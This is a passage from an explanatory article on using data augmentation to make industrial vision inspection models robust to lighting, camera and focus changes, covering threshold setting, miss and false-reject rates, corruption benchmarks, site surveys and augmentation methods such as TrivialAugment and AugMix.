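# Using Data Augmentation to Make Industrial Vision Systems Robust Without Losing Clean Accuracy

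## What is being promised, and how it is measured

Data augmentation is a technique for training image-recognition models. During training, software randomly darkens, blurs, tilts or otherwise alters the example images but keeps their labels, so that the model learns to give the same answer when the picture is imperfect. The term also covers adding computer-generated images to the training set. Factories are a natural place to use augmentation because many production lines photograph every part and use a model to pass or reject it, and the photographs change over time even when the parts do not. *From Benchmarks to Reality* (Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' report on an inspection contest, lists typical causes: the part sits differently in the frame, the camera's angle or focus shifts, lamps age, and stray light gets in. A model that cannot handle these changes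 may start to reject good parts.

The promise is that a model trained with augmentation will keep working when image capture changes and will make no more errors than before on ordinary images. Checking either part requires a clear definition of "error", because a product can look good under one definition and bad under another.

### From photograph to decision

An inspection model is a function with many adjustable numbers. It takes an image and returns a score, and a high score means the part looks defective. Training sets those numbers, and engineers train these models in two main ways.

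To train a supervised model, engineers collect photographs of good and defective parts and label each one. The training program feeds in a batch of images, compares the model's scores with the labels, and adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this thousands of times. But a well-run factory produces few defective parts to photograph. *Kaputt* (2025), which introduced a large dataset of damaged items, reports strong results for supervised models trained on many defective examples and much weaker results for those trained on few.

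A normal-only detector avoids the problem by training on good parts alone and flagging whatever differs from them. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues, 2025), a study from the car-parts supplier Valeo and the chipmaker Intel, describes this as the predominant approach. PatchCore is a widely used detector of this kind. It uses a network already trained on general photographs to turn every small patch of every good image into a list of numbers, and it stores the lists. When a new image arrives, PatchCore measures how far each of its patches lies from the nearest stored one and takes the largest distance as the image's score.

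Either way the factory needs a yes or a no, so someone has to pick a threshold. Zhang and Du (2026), in *Bounded AUKS*, write the rule as: flag the part if its score $S$ exceeds the threshold $\theta$. Two kinds of error follow. A miss is a defective part that the system passes as good, and a false reject is a good part that the system flags as defective:

$$\text{miss rate} = P(S \le \theta \mid \text{defective}), \qquad \text{false-reject rate} = P(S > \theta \mid \text{good})$$

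Raising the threshold trades false rejects for misses, and lowering it does the opposite.

Reported accuracy can depend heavily on which images are used to set the threshold. Researchers often tune it on the labelled test images, which a factory cannot do for defects it has not yet seen. In *The Threshold Paradox*, Cools, Stassin and Mahmoudi compared two ways of setting the threshold for one detector on a standard set of inspection images. Accuracy was 0.98 when they tuned the threshold on the test labels, but 0.79 when they used only good training images. With the threshold from training images, the detector still caught practically every defect, so the loss came almost entirely from false rejects. That threshold was too low because the detector had given its training images lower scores than new images of equally good parts.

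Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, sets the threshold on separate photographs of good parts, at or near the highest score among them. If the threshold is the highest of $m$ scores, the chance that the true false-reject rate is still above 1% is at most $0.99^m$, which drops below 5% at $m = 299$. A plant that wants 95% confidence in a false-reject rate of at most 1% therefore needs at least 299 independent images of good parts. With 150 images, the lowest rate it can support at that confidence is 1.98%. These figures assume that conditions stay the same, because a dimming lamp, for example, would shift the scores of good parts while the threshold stayed fixed.

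### Four pictures of one model

An imaginary production line makes 20,000 parts a day, of which 200 (1%) are defective and 19,800 are good. Its vision model misses 2% of the defective parts, or 4 a day, and rejects 1% of the good ones, or 198 a day.

The model's accuracy is 98.99%, since 19,798 of the 20,000 decisions are right. Passing every part without using the model would raise accuracy to 99.00%, but 200 defective parts a day would leave the factory. *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Applications, Its Challenges, Solutions, and Future Directions* (2025), a review of the field, warns that accuracy can mislead when one class is much rarer than the other. A more realistic and more worrying case is a retrained model that misses 8 defective parts a day and rejects 150 good ones. Its accuracy improves because it makes fewer errors in total, but twice as many defective parts get through.

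| | Misses a day | False rejects a day | Accuracy | AUROC consistent with these counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example model | 4 | 198 | 98.99% | 97.0% to 99.98% |
| Pass every part | 200 | 0 | 99.00% | any value |
| Retrained model | 8 | 150 | 99.21% | 95.3% to 99.97% |

Misses and false rejects also cost different amounts. A false reject leads to a second look or a scrapped part. On the example line, the model flags 394 parts a day, and about half of them are fine. Baitieva and colleagues put the cost of a miss significantly higher, so they report the percentage of good parts that a detector passes when its threshold lets 2% of defective parts through. The example model would pass 99%. PatchCore passed 16.5% on a dataset of real production defects, which on the example line would mean rejecting about 16,500 good parts a day. *LIBAD* (2026), a benchmark for battery-electrode inspection,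 similarly reports false rejects at the threshold that catches 95% of defects. Both measures slightly overstate a detector's performance, since finding the exact threshold requires labelled defects.

The same PatchCore run had an AUROC of 88.0%. AUROC, which most research papers on inspection report, is the probability that a random defective part scores higher than a random good one, so 50% is chance and 100% is a perfect ordering. Because it doesn't involve a threshold, it is useful for comparing detectors but nearly useless for predicting how many errors a detector will make in a day.

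The last column of the table shows how loosely AUROC is tied to the catch and false rejection rates at a single threshold. In the example model, 98% of defective parts score above the threshold and 99% of good parts score at or below it, so at least 0.98 × 0.99 = 97.0% of all pairs of a defective and a good part are in the right order. Only pairs of a missed part and a falsely rejected one, 0.02% of the total, are certain to be in the wrong order, so the AUROC could be anywhere from 97.0% to 99.98%. An AUROC in that range can also accompany much worse rates. Deng measured a detector with an AUROC of 97.4% that caught just 70.7% of small point defects while rejecting 6.8% of good parts, though the AUROC covered every defect type in the data. Across three random splits of the data, the detector's AUROC varied by about 0.6 points, while the share of point defects it caught ranged from 45.5%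 to 87.9%.

AUROC can also miss failures caused by changes in image capture. If a dirty lens added the same amount to every score, the order of the parts would not change and neither would AUROC, but good parts would start to cross the fixed threshold. Zhang and Du point out that two detectors can both have a perfect AUROC when one leaves a wide gap between good and defective scores and the other leaves almost none. When the gap is that narrow, even a small shift in scores from a change in lighting can cause parts to be misclassified.

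### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the -C test sets

Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on images that match the conditions for which engineers set the system up. Robust accuracy is the share of correct answers on images altered by a stated set of changes, averaged over those changes. The standard formula comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*:

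$$\text{clean} = P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x)=y\big), \qquad \text{robust} = \mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct label, $D$ is the ordinary supply of images, $f$ is the model, and $C$ is a set of corruptions, which are simulated image changes used for testing. The second formula measures how often the model's answer matches the original label after the image is altered with corruption $c$, averaged over the corruptions in $C$.

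Robust accuracy depends heavily on which conditions are in $C$. If $C$ contains only dim light and blur, weighted equally, a model that is right 98% of the time in dim light and 60% of the time under blur has a robust accuracy of 79%. Because this is an average, it doesn't describe the model's accuracy in a plant with ageing lamps or in one with a loose lens. Adversarial robustness is a separate subject that instead concerns the worst small change an attacker could design for a particular model.

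Hendrycks and Dietterich turned the formula into public test sets. They started from the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, and wrote 15 programs that each imitate one fault. Three add noise, four add blur, and four imitate weather or daylight (snow, frost, fog, brightness). The last four change contrast, stretch small regions, pixelate the image or compress it as a JPEG. Each program runs at five strengths, so the resulting test set, ImageNet-C, contains 75 altered versions of the original image set. They made CIFAR-10-C the same way from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as cats and trucks. According to the instructions that accompany the data, in the copy on ecosyste.ms, researchers should use the stored files rather than generate their own, so that everyone tests on identical images.

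Results on ImageNet-C usually appear as mean corruption error, where lower is better. For each of the 15 corruptions, one adds up the model's error rates over the five strengths and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an early network. The score is the average of these ratios, so AlexNet scores 100%. ResNet-50, a later and much better network, scored 76.7%, but its error on clean images was also lower, at 23.9% compared with AlexNet's 43.5%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the *extra* errors that corruption caused, ResNet-50 scored 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet. A rise in robust accuracy can therefore come entirely from a rise in clean accuracy, and one has to look at both to tell.

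### One image on its way through training

Suppose a training image shows a steel cap with no defects and is labeled "good". On the first pass through the training set, the software darkens the image by 15%. The model hasn't been trained on dark caps and gives it a score of 0.7, on a scale where 0 means good and 1 means defective. The correct score is 0, so the training program adjusts the model to lower its score for the darkened image. On the second pass, the software picks another random alteration and tilts the cap by two degrees, and on the third it adds grain. After a hundred passes, the model has been trained on a hundred versions of the cap, all labeled "good". The software alters images only during training, so on the production line the model receives the camera's pictures unchanged.

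A detector like PatchCore needs no adjusting. The altered copies add more patches to its store, so more things count as normal. This is the intended effect, but if some of those patches resemble defects, the detector may accept real defects as normal.

Altering *test* images is a different operation, used to measure how many of the model's answers change rather than to train it. The literature does not always distinguish the two. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Vock and colleagues, 2022), for instance, uses "data augmentation" for both. It is safer to reserve "augmentation" for training and "corruption" for testing, because mixing them up hides the problem of test overlap. If the same darkening program produces both the training images and the test images, a high robust accuracy shows little more than that the model can handle the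 alterations it was trained on. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the ImageNet-C corruptions for this reason, and they supply four extra ones (such as speckle noise and spatter on the lens) for use during development.

A factory's position differs slightly from a researcher's, because a factory that knows its lamps dim has good reason to train on darkened images. It must then test on photographs taken under lamps that have actually dimmed.

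### Three claims that need different evidence

The sales promise of "more robust, with no loss of accuracy" combines three claims: robust accuracy rises on a public benchmark, it also rises on images from the site where the system will be used, and errors on ordinary images do not increase.

There is plenty of evidence for the benchmark claim. *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a network trained on CIFAR-10 with only random cropping and mirroring reached 94.61% clean and 71.55% robust accuracy. Adding TrivialAugment, which alters training images with changes picked at random from a list, raised these to 96.83% and 87.1%. Robustness can also improve while clean accuracy falls. In the ImageNet-C leaderboard's entry for training on photographs repainted in other styles (from the copy on ecosyste.ms), mean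 corruption error fell from 76.7% to 69.3%, but the error on clean images rose from 23.85% to 25.41%.

These benchmarks are also less informative for recent models. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched a huge collection of web images of the kind used to train modern models and easily found pictures with the same sorts of noise and blur as ImageNet-C. Recent models all score well on ImageNet-C but differ widely on a new test with six deliberately bizarre distortions. An inspection system built on such a pretrained model may score well on ImageNet-C because the pretraining images included similar distortions, rather than because of the augmentation the supplier added.

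Evidence for the site claim must come from photographs of the actual parts under actual capture changes. MVTec AD 2, a dataset from the machine-vision company MVTec, provides such photographs for eight inspection tasks. All training images show defect-free parts. As Heckler-Kram and colleagues explain, one hidden test set uses the same lighting as the training images, and another shows the same scenes under lighting drawn at random from several set-ups, including some not used in training. Any gap between the two results therefore comes from the light. In their contest, the score measured how well a detector marked the defective pixels, with 100 as perfect. The winner scored 53.81 under regular light and 51.43 under mixed light. An older detector, EfficientAD, fell from 15.4 to 8.0.

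The organisers partly credit augmentation for the entrants' robustness, probably rightly, but the entrants also used stronger pretrained networks and better post-processing, and the contest did not separate the effects. A small drop in score also means very little without the starting score. PatchCore lost only 8% of its score when the lighting changed, less than some of the top entries, but its score was 3.7 to begin with.

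The claim about ordinary images is the one a factory most needs to verify, but benchmark results provide little evidence about it. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class and no decision threshold, and its accuracy score treats all errors as equally serious. On the example line, going from 4 misses a day to 8 would lower accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points if false rejects stayed the same, which no one would notice in a table of clean accuracies. Separate counts of misses and false rejects for the old and new models, on ordinary images from the line, would settle whether the claim holds.

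Each model also needs its own threshold, because retraining changes the scores. A careless choice of threshold can make either model look better. One fair method is to set each threshold on fresh images of good parts so that both models reject about 1% of them, and then compare how many defective parts each model misses. This comparison needs many defective parts. With only 100 in the test, a doubling of the miss rate from 2% to 4% means two more missed parts, a difference that chance could easily produce.

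## Finding the image changes that matter, and whether simulated ones can stand in for them

Augmentation takes effort and can reduce clean accuracy, so it should target only the image changes that the present model handles poorly. A plant can identify these changes before retraining by running a site survey. Engineers list the ways in which image capture varies on the line, photograph the same parts under each condition, and count the model's misses and false rejects without changing its threshold.

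### Surveying the site

Maintenance logs, cleaning schedules and the images on which operators overruled the model are good places to start the list. Most plants will end up with something like this:

| Change | How to produce it for the survey | What a software imitation tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Dim or uneven light | Turn the lamps down in steps; switch one off | Sensor noise, new shadows |
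| Stray daylight | Photograph in the morning, at noon and in the evening | Reflections that move across shiny surfaces |
| Wrong exposure | Lengthen or shorten the shutter time | Smearing when a moving part meets a slow shutter |
| Lost focus | Turn the focus ring in small steps | Blur that varies with the height of the surface |
| Moved camera | Shift or tilt the mount by a few millimetres or degrees | Sides of the part that come into view or disappear |
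| Dirty lens | Put dust or oil on a cover glass | Glare that depends on where the lamps are |
| New material | Photograph good parts from the new batch | Texture, colour and gloss that change together |

The photographs should show the same parts under every condition, except in tests of new material, which need new parts. Otherwise, fainter scratches in one batch could look like an effect of the lighting. MVTec followed this rule in the hidden test sets of its AD 2 dataset.

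Suppose the engineers of the example line set aside 300 good parts and 100 defective ones. Under ordinary conditions, the model rejects 3 of the good parts. It rejects 45 with the lamps turned down and 180 after the camera is knocked. At 19,800 good parts a day, those rates would produce 198, 2,970 and 11,880 false rejects a day.

The knocked camera does more harm than dim lamps on the day it happens, but frequency matters too. If the lamps are dim one day in five and someone knocks the camera one day in 200, dim lamps cause an average of about 554 extra false rejects per day and the knocked camera about 58, so the lamps take priority. Missed defects need a separate count, made the same way.

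### How much detectors lose

Detectors trained only on normal images are particularly vulnerable to changes in how images are captured because, as *NFAD* (2026) points out, a change in lighting or viewpoint can itself look like a defect.

Baitieva and colleagues measured how much image changes hurt eight normal-only detectors. They first simulated the changes in software, using test images from three groups of inspection datasets. According to their appendix, the program picked one or two of three categories (camera quality, lighting and camera position) for each image and applied one random alteration from each category. An image might receive blur or noise, a brightness change of up to half, a dark shadow, a rotation of up to five degrees, a crop or a change of perspective.

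PatchCore's AUROC fell from 91.6% to 74.4%. RD4AD, which trains one network to reproduce another's internal features on good parts and flags the places where the reproduction fails, fell from 90.7% to 48.6%, slightly worse than chance. The eight detectors lost between 17 and 42 points.

Baitieva and colleagues attribute PatchCore's relative stability to the layers it uses. A pretrained network processes an image in stages, and PatchCore skips the output of the first stage, which they suspect is what causes trouble for RD4AD. Skipping it also makes PatchCore worse at finding small defects.

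Baitieva and colleagues call their measure of good parts passed, introduced earlier, Presorted Good at 2%, or PG2. With $\theta_2$ as the threshold that lets 2% of defective parts through, it is:

$$\text{PG2} = P(S \le \theta_2 \mid \text{good}), \qquad \text{where } P(S \le \theta_2 \mid \text{defective}) = 0.02$$

A perfect detector gets 100%. One that assigned scores at random would get 2%, because good and defective parts would fall below the threshold equally often. The name comes from using such a detector as a first sorter, which clears some parts so that human inspectors have fewer to check.

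| Detector | AUROC, simulated changes | PG2, simulated changes | AUROC, real changes (AeBAD) | PG2, real changes (AeBAD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 91.6 → 74.4 | 40.9 → 14.2 | 71.9 → 70.3 | 11.7 → 15.2 |
| RD4AD | 90.7 → 48.6 | 44.7 → 2.0 | 80.7 → 77.0 | 38.7 → 31.7 |
| MMR | 91.2 → 65.2 | 44.4 → 17.3 | 84.8 → 81.8 | 26.1 → 23.7 |
| GLASS | 86.3 → 55.9 | 28.8 → 5.8 | 72.7 → 55.6 | 15.7 → 4.9 |

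On the example line, PatchCore's fall from 40.9% to 14.2% would mean rejecting about 17,000 good parts a day instead of about 11,700. RD4AD's 2.0% is the same as random scoring would achieve.

The averages also hide large differences between products. On eight products with laboratory-made defects, PatchCore's PG2 fell from 39.0% to 0.7%. On a dataset of real production defects, it fell only from 16.5% to 13.0%, even though AUROC dropped by almost 19 points. Anyone looking only at AUROC would have expected serious damage in both cases.

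PG2 has two weaknesses as a survey measure. It sets a new threshold for each test set, so it misses the harm done when scores shift and the threshold stays the same. It also depends on very few images. With 200 defective photographs, the four lowest-scoring ones determine the threshold.

### Real changes, one at a time

The last two columns of the table come from AeBAD, a set of photographs of aircraft-engine blades. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Industrial Anomaly Detection with Domain Shift*, made it because inspectors look at blades through a small hole in the engine, and the view and lighting depend on where the hole is. The blades came from real engines or were full-size replicas. The single-blade part has 521 training images, all of good blades. One of its four test sets matches the training conditions, and the other three change the background, the lighting or the camera's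 viewpoint.

Baitieva and colleagues found mostly small losses on AeBAD, from under 2 points of AUROC for PatchCore to 17 for GLASS. These results don't show that real changes reduce performance less than simulated ones, because the two experiments used different products with different defects, and the changes differed in kind and strength. PatchCore also started at only 71.9% on the blades, so its score had less room to fall.

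Averaging over the three changes also hides that a new viewpoint lowers scores most. When Zhang and colleagues scored each test set separately, PatchCore reached 75.2% under the training conditions, 74.1% with a new background and 74.6% in new light, but only 60.1% from a new viewpoint. RD4AD and their own detector, MMR, also lost most when the viewpoint changed, and both scored slightly higher in new light than under the training conditions. The heat maps show that the new viewpoint lowered scores because the detectors marked sound areas of good blades as defective.

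Lighting mattered more than viewpoint for a different kind of model, so these figures alone don't justify worrying about the camera mount and ignoring the lamps. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Online Aero-Engine Blade Defect Detection via Dual-Alignment Test-Time Adaptation*, trained seven supervised detectors on AeBAD images with a labelled box around each defect. They scored the detectors with mAP@50, which measures how reliably a detector finds and names defects. A predicted box must overlap the true one by at least half to count. A new background lowered the detectors' scores by 4 to 7 points, and a new viewpoint lowered them by 9 to 18. New lighting caused the largest drop for every detector, at 14 to 22 points.

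Wang and colleagues used no augmentation, which may partly explain the difference, and mAP@50 and AUROC are not on a common scale. Still, the ranking of harmful image changes reversed on photographs from the same source, so a plant has to run the survey on the model it uses.

### What lighting alone does

MVTec AD 2 isolates the effect of lighting better than AeBAD does. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 8,000 high-resolution images of eight inspection tasks, including transparent and overlapping objects and extremely small defects. Each task has at least four lighting conditions, including underexposure, overexposure and extra lamps. The best detectors tested averaged below 60% on AU-PRO, which measures how fully a detector covers each defective region while marking few good pixels.

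*Reproducing INP-Former* (Liang and Osorio Rivera, 2026) lists results from that work under a strict limit on wrongly marked pixels. On images of 512 by 512 pixels, PatchCore's score fell from 41.9% to 35.8% when the lighting changed from regular to mixed, and EfficientAD's fell from 40.0% to 25.3%. At half that resolution, both detectors scored lower but also lost fewer points, so a change of image size between two surveys can look like a change in robustness.

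How the detectors rank also depends on the score used. *SuperAD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces results for the same detectors using F1, the score in the MVTec AD 2 contest, which requires a fixed yes or no for each pixel. PatchCore's F1 of 3.7 under regular light is the lowest of the seven older methods, although its AU-PRO is slightly higher than EfficientAD's. Its heat maps rank pixels tolerably well, but the threshold separates defective pixels from normal ones badly. When the light varied, MSFlow's F1 fell from 21.8 to 9.0, while RD4AD's fell only from 18.1 to 16.7.

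These averages don't show which lighting conditions a plant should worry about. The public part of the dataset includes annotated images from every lighting condition, and Liang and Osorio Rivera used them to break down the results by condition for INP-Former, a recent normal-only detector. INP-Former extracts a few typical patterns from each image, rebuilds the image's features from them, and flags the places where the rebuilt features differ from the originals.

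Underexposure lowered the AUROC of INP-Former, with its default six patterns, by 4.0 points and its AU-PRO by 4.7. Overexposure made almost no difference. Another lighting change lowered AUROC by only 1.7 points but AU-PRO by 9.3, so the detector still ranked the images about as well as before but was much worse at showing where the defect was. Under that same change, a version with a single pattern lost 5.1 points of AUROC and 4.3 of AU-PRO, which makes it the more robust of the two only if the plant needs to locate defects rather than just detect them.

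These figures are rough because they come from one training run, and each product has 15 defective and only 4 to 12 good images per condition. With five good images, moving one from the lowest score to the highest changes AUROC by 20 points. The survey on the example line would not have this problem because it includes 300 good parts.

Comparing scores across datasets can also overstate the effect of a lighting change. INP-Former's AUROC falls from 99.7% on the older MVTec AD dataset to 63.4% on MVTec AD 2, but it reaches only 68.2% on MVTec AD 2 even under regular light, so most of the gap must come from harder parts and defects. *SPARC* (2026) gives the same warning about PatchCore, whose AU-PRO (with a looser limit) drops from 92.7% on the old dataset to 53.8% on the new one. Only a comparison within one dataset, or within one plant, isolates the effect of the change.

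The detector with the highest score on clean images is not necessarily the best one when capture conditions change, either. Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, studied assembly errors such as a missing or extra part. They randomly left each test image unchanged, darkened it or shrank it within the frame, and scored all the images together. CSAD had the best clean AUROC, 97.7%, but fell to 68.1% on this mixture, and SALAD fell from 96.4% to 62.3%. LogSAD had a clean AUROC of only 89.2% but scored higher than both on the mixture, at 73.9%.

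### Do simulated changes predict real ones?

Simulation is attractive because a few lines of code can produce ten strengths of blur overnight from already labelled photographs. If the results matched those from real capture changes, most of the survey would be unnecessary.

Pemula, Zhang and Dabeer (2025), in *Robust AD*, doubted this and built a benchmark, RobustAD, from real changes. The *RobustAD Dataset* card lists three kinds of object: circuit boards with scratches, solder faults or missing components; shiny metal car parts with dents, chips or pores; and piles with too many or too few packets. Each detector is trained on images from one set of conditions, then tested on separate sets in which the lighting, position, rotation, distance, background or shadows have changed. For the circuit boards, the lighting varied because the photographs were taken in the morning, afternoon and evening.

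To sum up the damage, Pemula and colleagues introduced the Average Relative Drop. The name suggests a percentage, but the published figures are plain points, averaged over the $K$ changed conditions, with any improvement counted as zero:

$$\text{ARD} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \min\big(0,\; A_k - A_{\text{source}}\big)$$

$A_{\text{source}}$ is the detector's score under the training conditions, and $A_k$ is its score under change $k$. Gains count as zero so that a higher score under an easy condition doesn't offset a loss under another.

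They also ran the same detectors on the older MVTec AD images with simulated brightness changes, contrast changes, defocus blur and noise. *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (2023) had applied these four corruptions to the same images at strength 3 on the five-step scale. The table gives the average points lost in AUPR, a metric related to AUROC whose chance level is the share of defective images in the test set.

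| Detector | Simulated changes | Metal parts, real | Packets, real | Circuit boards, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaDiM | 2.8 | 12.2 | 38.1 | 57.8 |
| PatchCore | 0.9 | 3.4 | 34.8 | 26.9 |
| RD4AD | 1.4 | 9.3 | 25.1 | 43.7 |
| GNL | 0.6 | 8.2 | 29.0 | 66.4 |

All four detectors look nearly unaffected in the simulated test (first column), but those results are a poor guide to choosing one for a circuit-board line. GNL, a method designed for changed conditions, lost the least performance under simulation but the most on the circuit boards, where PatchCore held up best.

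As with Baitieva and colleagues, the simulated and real changes involve different products, so the table doesn't prove that simulation itself is at fault. But simulated changes did far more damage than real ones in the first comparison and far less in the second. The most likely reason is that people set the strength of a simulated change by hand, and without photographs from the site they can't know whether it is too high or too low.

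RobustAD also shows anyone planning a survey that the damage depends on both the product and the change. New lighting lowered PatchCore's AUROC by 4 points on the packets and 22 on the circuit boards, while a new background lowered it by 49 on the packets. On the metal parts, changed lighting *raised* PatchCore's AUROC from 87.9% to 96.6%. Either better light or easier parts could explain this, because the two test sets contain different numbers of defective images and so cannot match part for part.

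On the boards, GNL's AUROC under changed lighting was 20%. A detector that couldn't tell good boards from defective ones would get about 50%, so GNL must have tended to give good boards higher anomaly scores than defective ones. This could happen if the photographer took the good boards at one time of day and the defective boards at another. Whatever the cause, a survey should alternate good and defective parts under each condition.

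### Choosing better simulations

Doubts about simulated tests predate these industrial datasets. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and found that robustness to simulated changes often carried over little or not at all to changes that arise in real data.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, asked whether a better choice of corruptions would help. They started with 40 corruptions and measured how closely each pair was related by training one model on images altered with the first corruption and another on images altered with the second. The two counted as related if each model also became more robust to the other's corruption.

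The 40 corruptions fell into six groups. Five were roughly geometry, blur, lighting, fine-grained artefacts such as noise, and colour, and the sixth was a mixture. Laugros and colleagues then checked the groups on 21 other models. Robustness to two corruptions from the same group had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.10 for corruptions from different groups, so a model's robustness to noise is almost no help in predicting its robustness to rotation.

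Next they assembled thousands of small benchmarks and compared each with five test sets whose images had not been artificially corrupted, such as photographs of objects from odd angles. They checked whether the models that lost the least accuracy on a benchmark also lost the least on the test sets. Six corruptions from only two groups gave an average correlation of 0.67. Six corruptions from six different groups gave 0.72, and eighteen spread evenly over all six groups gave 0.75. ImageNet-C, which is heavy on noise and blur, gave 0.70. The correlation fell when some groups had many more corruptions than others.

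So a simulated test should draw equally on every group, since testing only noise and blur covers little. The improvement is modest, though. A correlation of 0.75 accounts for a little over half of the variation between models, and it describes their ranking, not the size of their losses. The five test sets also include sketches and artistic renditions, which look little like production-line images. On one of the sets, a new collection of ordinary photographs, ImageNet-C was the better predictor.

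Simulation seems to work best when it imitates one specific change. Laugros and colleagues note earlier evidence that robustness to simulated blur predicts robustness to real blur well. A plant's engineers can check whether simulation works for their own changes, such as dimmer lighting. They turn the lamps down, photograph the survey parts, and darken the ordinary photographs of those parts in software until the average brightness matches. If the model gives each part nearly the same score in both versions, the engineers can use software to simulate the brightness levels they didn't photograph. If the scores differ, the simulation has left out something that affects them.

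Matching the images themselves is important because the same setting can represent different changes in lighting. Efe and Temizel darkened images by multiplying every pixel value by 0.8, 0.6 or 0.4. On a camera that records light linearly, a factor of 0.6 corresponds to a lamp at 60% of its normal output. Many cameras store brightness on a curved scale, with a typical exponent of 2.2, and for them the same factor corresponds to a lamp at $0.6^{2.2}$, or about a third, of its normal output. Efe and Temizel point out that their simulation lacks the sensor noise and uneven illumination of real dim light, and they make no claim about real capture changes.

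### Keeping the test separate from the training

Simulation also risks overlap between training and test conditions, and this risk grows once augmentation begins. According to Efe and Temizel, RobustAD warns that training with a benchmark's own alterations can leak its test conditions to the model.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie studied the effect in *On Interaction between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) by measuring how similar each augmentation was to each corruption in a network's internal representation. The closer the two were, the lower the model's error on that corruption. They then built a new set of corruptions deliberately unlike those in ImageNet-C, and several augmentation methods with strong ImageNet-C results did much worse on it. So an augmentation can be close to a test corruption without matching it exactly or sharing its name.

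Training the model twice, with and without alterations like those in the test, shows how large the inflation is. Efe and Temizel did this with their own detector, a classifier that learns from good images and from AI-edited pictures of assembly errors. The full training recipe darkened and shrank images over the same ranges as the test. For the second version, they removed every alteration of that kind, including changes to contrast, tone and sharpness.

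| Version | AUROC, unaltered images | AUROC, mixed test |
|---|---|---|
| With overlap | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| Without overlap | 93.2 | 92.5 |

Overlap added 1.6 points on the mixed test and about as much on unaltered images, so the extra variety in training may have helped in general. The second version still lost only 0.7 points under the changes, and Efe and Temizel base their claim of robustness only on that version. Some of its robustness may come from the blur and noise still in its training.

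A supplier's claim deserves the same check. The buyer can ask for the list of training alterations, with their ranges, and compare it with the list of test alterations. Removing only exact duplicates is not enough, because corruptions within a group are closely related. If the test includes darkening, for example, the comparison model should train without any lighting changes.

The plant's final model can still train on darkened images, as long as it is tested on real photographs taken in dim light. If the engineers add survey images to the training set, the same part must not appear in the test, or the model may succeed by recognising the part rather than by handling the lighting. Tuning on test images can cause a milder form of this problem. Zhang, Chen and colleagues chose the threshold for their SuperAD detector on the public test images of MVTec AD 2, which cover every lighting condition.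 The contest allowed this, but it makes the hidden test a weaker measure of performance under unfamiliar lighting.

Public datasets of real changes can help engineers make a first selection of detectors, if the licences allow it. MVTec forbids commercial use of MVTec AD 2, but RobustAD's licence permits it with attribution. The final test has to use images from the plant. The engineers should divide the survey parts into two groups before any tuning starts, use the first group to choose augmentations and thresholds, and photograph the second on different days. They should leave the second group's images unopened until the old and new models are ready to compare.

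## How the main augmentation methods work and what they score

Once a survey has shown which image changes cause errors, engineers can imitate those changes directly in the training images, for example by darkening some pictures if dim lamps are the problem. Most published methods apply a much wider mixture of alterations, in the hope that a model trained on enough variety will also work on images with changes the survey didn't identify.

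Researchers have tested these methods mainly on supervised classifiers of everyday photographs. The usual datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet, and TinyImageNet, a smaller, 200-class version of ImageNet. The scores can help a plant choose which method to try first, but they don't predict how many defects it will miss or how many good parts it will reject. "Ordinary training" below means training with little more than random cropping and mirroring.

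### One random alteration per image

TrivialAugment (Müller and Hutter, 2021) is the simplest of the general methods and has nothing to tune. For each training image, it picks one operation at random from a list that includes rotation and brightness changes, picks a strength at random from 0 to 30, and applies the operation once. It might tilt the steel cap slightly on one pass and brighten it strongly on the next.

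*RandAugment* (2019) has two settings, the number of operations applied in sequence to each image and a single strength for all of them. Engineers find good values by training the model repeatedly, which Müller and Hutter estimate takes 4 to 80 times as much computing as one training run. RandAugment simplifies AutoAugment, in which a second network learns which operations to combine. AutoAugment's search for CIFAR-10 took more than half a year of computing on one graphics processor.

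Searching for an augmentation policy seems to improve clean accuracy very little. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 network reached 77.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training, 77.6% with either AutoAugment or RandAugment, and 78.1% with TrivialAugment. Robust accuracy can rise by more than clean accuracy. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists a ResNet-50 whose mean corruption error on ImageNet-C fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with TrivialAugment, while its clean accuracy rose from 75.7% to 76.7%.

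Some of that robustness may come from overlap with the test, because the augmentation operations and ImageNet-C both include brightness and contrast changes. Siedel and colleagues also tested their models on corruptions that Mintun, Kirillov and Xie designed to be unlike the standard ones. On CIFAR-100, TrivialAugment added 16.9 points of accuracy on the standard corruptions and 12.0 on the unfamiliar ones; on TinyImageNet, it added 15.0 and 6.4. The two sets of corruptions also differ in difficulty, so the gap doesn't measure overlap alone, but the smaller figures are the safer guide to how a model will handle a change that isn't among the augmentation operations.

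### AugMix: several altered copies and a penalty for disagreement

Chaining more operations gives more variety, but a picture that the software has rotated, stretched and recoloured in turn soon stops looking like the original. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, limit the damage by averaging. Their program builds a training image as follows:

1. It makes three copies of the original and puts each through its own random chain of one to three operations.
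2. It draws three random weights that add up to 1 and averages the copies with those weights.
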